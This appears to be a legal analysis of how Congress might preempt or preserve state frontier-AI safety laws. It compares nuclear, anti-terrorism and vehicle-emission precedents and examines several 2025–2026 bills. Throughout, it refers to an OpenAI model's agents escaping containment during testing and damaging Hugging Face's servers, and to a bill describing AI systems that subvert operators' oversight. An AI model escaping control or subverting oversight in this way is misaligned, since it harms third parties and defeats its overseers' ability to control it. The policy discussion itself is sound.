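FindLaw's *SAFETY Act Provides Sweeping Liability Limitations for Qualified Anti-Terrorism Products and Services* explains that the seller's liability is capped at an amount of insurance set for the particular technology. Victims cannot collect punitive damages. For technologies that receive a further certification, a court presumes that it should dismiss the case unless the plaintiff proves that the company obtained the certification by fraud, according to American City & County's *Anti-Terrorism Contractors Get Liability Relief*.

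All of this depends on a finding by the secretary of homeland security that the event was an act of terrorism. The definition requires an unlawful act that causes harm and uses methods "designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss", and does not mention a political motive. In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed 58 people at a concert whose security contractor had SAFETY Act approval. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, asked federal courts in 2018 to rule that the law protected it from survivors' claims, although no secretary had found that the shooting was terrorism. MGM later settled for up to $800 million, so no court decided whether the protection could apply without a finding.

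In nuclear law, an official finding can help victims. In 1966 Congress let the commission require licensees to waive certain defenses, including that they were not at fault, if the commission found that an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" had taken place. The commission considered making that finding after Three Mile Island but declined, so the people who sued had to rely on the ordinary rules.

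Congress could attach either set of consequences to an official finding of loss of control. Under the nuclear model, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. A law modeled on the SAFETY Act would require Hugging Face to sue in federal court and limit what it could collect. That model would make much less sense, because the SAFETY Act protects businesses whose products failed to stop someone else's attack, while an AI version would protect the company whose own system did the damage. It would more naturally protect a firm that sold monitoring software that missed the escape.

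The SAFETY Act's wording would also leave much of California's case unaffected. The provision that sends suits to federal court covers claims for lost property, injury and death, and Bonta's claims for civil penalties and an order to change OpenAI's testing are arguably none of these. *Silkwood* has nearly the opposite effect, since it protects victims' suits and endangers the state's.

Any such finding gives one official great power, often before the facts are known, as when California's emergency officials assessed the Hugging Face attack. A federal official might also have to rule on a company that had just signed a voluntary accord with the president. A careful definition would reduce both problems, and the nuclear definition is a better model than SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The nuclear definition covers the release of radioactive material from its "intended place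 of confinement" with substantial damage outside the site. A similar definition for AI agents would not require a death or proof that the model had deceived its developer.

### What nuclear regulation had from the start

Advocates of exclusive federal authority over AI find nuclear power the most attractive precedent, but the comparison fails where they need it to hold. The Atomic Energy Commission existed before any private company could own a reactor, and the 1954 act required a licence to handle dangerous material. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the NRC now keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear facility. Regulators could also measure the hazard. Evidence at the Silkwood trial showed that the plant could not account for 4.4 kilograms of plutonium, or 0.522% of what it had received, when the federal limit was 0.5%.

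Frontier AI has no federal licensing or resident inspectors, and it took a state investigation to get a count of OpenAI's escapes. In *Pacific Gas* the Court could hold that the federal government occupied the field of nuclear safety because a commission and a detailed statute already regulated it. If Congress declared frontier AI exclusively federal before building an agency, there would be no comparable federal regulation, and only state damages suits like those *Silkwood* preserved would remain. Those suits would depend on how Congress worded the declaration, although Justice White's reluctance in *Silkwood* to assume that Congress had silently abolished every remedy would help the victims.

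Nuclear power also differs from AI in the order of events. The federal government created the nuclear industry and regulated it before the states had significant rules, whereas three states have enacted frontier AI safety laws and Congress has enacted none. The history of car exhaust limits is closer to AI's. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s, and manufacturers asked for a national standard only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but let California, which had moved first, apply for permission to keep stricter ones.

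## How Congress could divide authority by statute

Congress could override the three state frontier AI laws, as it overrode most states' exhaust limits in 1967, or it could let them stand. It could do either without first deciding whether loss of control is a national-security matter or a product-safety harm. If Congress overrides the laws, the wording of the preemption clause would determine which powers states lose. Members of Congress have proposed four versions of that clause since 2025, and they would treat an AI's escape during testing very differently.

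### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the broadest version in May 2025, as part of a budget bill. Section 43201(c) would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like other technology with a comparable function. Hung (2026) uses a Portland ordinance to illustrate the kind of local rule the ban threatened.

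The ban did not distinguish between building a model and using one, or between catastrophic risks and everyday ones. If it had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The ban's breadth helped defeat it, because child-safety groups and Republican governors opposed it for reasons that had little to do with frontier models.

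### A three-year ban on regulating development

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It offered federal audits and incident reports in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption.

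The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model "prior to its deployment", including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause leaves in place general laws, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. A model that its developer never releases is always "prior to its deployment", so AI-specific state laws would not have applied to the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, however long OpenAI used it internally.

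People disagree about how many other state laws the clause would preempt. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office named two California laws besides the frontier safety statutes. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the other concerns watermarks on AI content. Bullock expects courts to go further and strike down a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state rules on children's chatbots.

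His reasoning rests on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a dispute over pigs separate from the Proposition 12 case. In 2008 an undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse abusing cows too sick to stand. California then required slaughterhouses to kill any animal that could not walk and banned the sale of its meat. Federal rules let inspectors examine pigs that cannot walk and sometimes pass them for slaughter, and a federal statute bars states from adding to federal requirements for slaughterhouse operations.

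The Supreme Court unanimously rejected California's argument that its sales ban regulated only what happened after slaughter. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", and that if it were allowed to stand, a state could impose any rule on them "just by framing it as a ban on the sale of meat".

Bullock expects a similar functional test for the Great American AI Act. He reads "specifically regulating" as narrower than "relating to" and broader than "expressly regulates", two phrases Congress has used before. "Relating to" would cover any state law connected with the subject. "Expressly regulates", the wording of the federal law on junk email, covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject. On his reading, California could not avoid preemption by banning the release of any model whose developer had failed to contain it during training. The ban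 would formally regulate deployment, but a company could obey it only by changing how it trains.

Bullock's reading is a prediction, because Congress has never used the phrase in a preemption clause. A state could argue that "specifically", a word the slaughterhouse statute did not contain, calls for a narrower test. He is probably right about laws that leave a developer no other way to comply. But Kagan also noted that the federal government had conceded that general state laws, such as building codes and workplace-safety rules, would usually still apply to slaughterhouses.

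### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report safety incidents. The sponsors aimed the clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Nat Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

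The federal incident-reporting rules would be stronger than the state rules they replaced. The bill lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no requirement of death or injury and no exception for testing. If OpenAI's models were above the computing threshold, the company would almost certainly have had to report the July attack under the bill, although California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

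The word "new" could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes, which would leave SB 53 in force, or any obligations that go beyond the federal ones. The sponsors plainly intended to displace SB 53, and the ban on enforcing state laws as well as adopting them supports the second reading. A judge might still give little weight to a summary written in a congressional office.

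The bill's timing is a bigger problem. Section 9 would end state disclosure and audit laws on the day of enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. The June draft would have let states regulate again after three years, but Section 9 has no expiry date, so states could not do so even if the Commerce Department ran the federal system badly.

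Some lawsuits would also be barred. The largest developers would have to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, called independent verification organisations, to assess their safety measures. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The victim could still sue the developer under general state law.

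### Turning the ceiling into a floor

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised act would let states keep laws more protective than its own requirements but would override weaker ones "to create a federal floor", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

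That division is hard to apply because one law can be stricter than another in some ways and weaker in others. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while the June draft gave them 15 days. But New York requires a report of loss of control only when someone dies or is hurt, and the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might reach a different answer from one that compared them clause by clause.

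The medical-privacy rules issued under a 1996 act leave "more stringent" state laws in force, and the federal health department had to write a six-part definition of that phrase. An AI statute that preserved stricter state laws would need a similar definition, or judges would have to decide which of two safety rules protects people better.

### Three cases

Three cases, two of them hypothetical, show how the four versions differ. In the first, New York requires yearly audits by auditors whom the state chooses and pays, to cure the conflict of interest that Bullock sees in Illinois's system. In the second, California lets an official order a laboratory to isolate its agents or stop a test after an alarm like the one OpenAI received on 27 June. The third is Attorney General Bonta's actual claim that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance.

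| Proposal | New York's audit law | California's containment order | Bonta's nuisance suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Barred for ten years | Barred for ten years | Probably survives |
| Great American AI Act | Barred for three years | Barred for three years | Survives, but the remedy is vulnerable |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Barred with no end date | Not expressly barred | Survives, except perhaps for ordered audits or reports |
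| Trahan's outline | Survives if more protective | Probably survives | Survives |

The first three proposals would defeat New York's audit law. Under the June draft, the state could try to limit its auditors to models already on the market, but those auditors would then miss the pre-release testing in which agents have escaped. Under Trahan's outline, New York would argue that auditors who do not depend on the developer for their fees are more protective than federal ones, and a laboratory could reply that auditors with less expertise offer no protection.

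The sponsors' changes between June and July make a large difference to the containment order. The June draft would bar the order because it directly regulates what a developer does before deployment. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would not bar it, because that section covers only disclosure, audits and reports.

A developer would instead argue that the order conflicts with section 8. That section lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", with the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. A first order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer could say that a state upsets this balance if it stops tests on weaker evidence, and that the bill preserves state laws on the use of AI only if they impose no training or evaluation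 obligations on developers.

California would have the better argument. Congress would have listed the subjects closed to states without including containment, and the proviso about training limits only what the bill expressly saves. Section 8 would be the exclusive means for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds, but it does not mention state officials. Commerce would also have struggled to use section 8 in July, because the damage was far below its thresholds and the secretary would have had to find that something much worse was imminent. A state order would cover escapes that are serious but not catastrophic.

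Bonta's suit does best because all four versions spare general laws, and California's nuisance statute applies to landfills as well as laboratories. His remedy is less secure. Under the June draft, OpenAI could cite *National Meat* and argue that an injunction on how it runs tests functions as a rule on development. California would answer that the draft preempts only laws that specifically regulate development, and that nuisance law doesn't become specific when a judge applies it to one company. Under the FRONTIER Act, the remedy is at risk because section 9(b) includes an "order" among the state requirements it bars. A judge could probably tell OpenAI to contain its agents, but might not be able to make it hire auditors or send incident reports to the state.

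A clause that preserves general laws also gives less protection than its wording suggests. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a crash sued Honda for not fitting her 1987 Accord with a driver's airbag. The federal car-safety statute said that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still ruled against her, five votes to four, because the Transportation Department had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. If the Commerce Department wrote rules that deliberately let each laboratory choose its own containment methods, OpenAI could make the same argument against an injunction requiring a particular method.

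Most known escapes happened during testing or training. If the federal government regulated development and states regulated deployment, states would oversee the stage in which much less has gone wrong. A state would then have only its general laws for an escape during testing, and if the federal statute did not preserve those, the state would have no law to apply.

States could respond by writing new general laws. California could, for example, require people to pay for the damage when their automated software breaks into someone else's computer, without proof of carelessness. That rule would cover a bank's faulty program as well as a laboratory's agents, so it would have a good claim to be generally applicable. A judge who followed *National Meat* would still look at whom it affected in practice, and legislative hearings focused on OpenAI would make it easier to find that the law was not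 generally applicable.

### Choosing an agency

Congress also classifies a hazard when it decides who will deal with it. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would make the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001, responsible for loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Companies would have to remain able to shut down their most powerful systems and report incidents within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, and defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

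The bill responds to the Hugging Face attack but would probably not have covered it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it must involve a system that the company offers to others. Lieu could argue that the incident was no longer part of a test once the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI never offered the main model to anyone. If Congress combined this bill with the June draft, states would lose the power to make AI-specific rules for testing, and the federal shutdown power would not cover testing either.

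The FRONTIER Act would put the Commerce Department in charge, through a new under secretary for AI security. Apart from that defense-sounding title, the bill resembles business regulation. It defines developers by their operations in interstate commerce, and notices of emergency orders would go to the congressional committees for commerce and the judiciary, not those for intelligence or the armed services. The president and all departments, including the security agencies, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. A developer could seek a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic had no comparable right in June, when Commerce used export controls against Fable 5. Under the bill, officials could still use those controls for lesser dangers.

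The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, Republican of Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, would make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing before deploying them. The Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, would run the program. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that breaks its operators' rules or subverts their oversight, which describes the July agents well. But the bill would work mainly by withholding permission to deploy, which would have little effect on a company with no plan to release a model.

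The same month, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which goes furthest towards the product category. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general sue over defects in federal court. States could keep stronger laws. The act would settle the argument over whether software is a product, although a company could still argue that an unreleased prototype had not reached anyone as a product.

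Hawley evidently saw no contradiction in backing both a testing programme and lawsuits, and there isn't one. Testing is meant to keep dangerous systems off the market, while lawsuits compensate the people those systems hurt. The choice of agency also doesn't settle what states may do, since Congress could give loss of control to Homeland Security and still leave states room to act, as it did with rail security.

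### Uniform rules or stronger state ones

According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the sponsors' reason for section 9 is that uniform standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), makes the same argument on behalf of its member technology companies. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. He counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

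The $600 billion estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast points out. It also covers state AI laws in general, so very little of it can depend on whether a handful of companies send New York a report within 72 hours. The patchwork argument is stronger for audits, because three states, each with its own auditors, could make a laboratory explain the same tests three times and learn little from it. The argument is weaker for containment, because a laboratory that isolates its agents well enough for the strictest state has normally satisfied the others.

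Lieu would let federal rules displace state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", but he has said he would reject a bill that treats the federal standard as a ceiling. He and his co-chairs on a Democratic AI commission said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The privacy group EPIC has long argued that federal privacy law should set a floor, so that states can respond to new practices before Congress does. The idea also has Republican support in the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, sponsored a bill in 2026 to make frontier developers publish safety plans, and the White House opposed it.

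Experience with incident reports favours a floor. A floor would have let any state widen its definition of a reportable incident once California's proved too narrow for the July attack, whereas a ceiling would have made everyone wait for Congress or the Commerce Department. According to Bullock, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

However, a floor would give business groups that backed the June draft, such as the Business Software Alliance, less reason to support the bill. Industry supported preemption to get one set of rules, and a floor would add federal duties to the state ones. States could reduce the burden by accepting federal reports in place of state ones, as the three frontier laws already allow. Bullock suggested a different bargain in July, in which states would give up only their catastrophic-risk laws on audits, transparency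 and incident reports in exchange for strong federal ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced comes close to this bargain.

### After the November elections

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, when any bill the old one has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

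None of the bills was close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and might combine the bill with 11 other pieces of the June draft for a vote by the full House in December. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill without his agreement and might advance it without him. Besides the floor, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lieu still wanted a vote on the Kill Switch Act before January, but it remained in the Homeland Security Committee.

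Lieu will have more influence in the new House. Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. He is drafting his own bill, which would set a federal floor for testing, auditing and disclosure. Moran, his Republican partner, will help lead a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members.

But Trump remains president until January 2029, and in March his administration asked Congress for a single, minimally burdensome national standard. If he vetoed a federal floor, its supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him. On the figures reported by 1 December, that would take at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended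 the original bill on these grounds in July. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, he called it imperfect but able to "actually pass this Congress".

States are likely to move sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have full control of six more state governments than before. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, where the attorney general can enforce general consumer-protection laws without a new AI statute.
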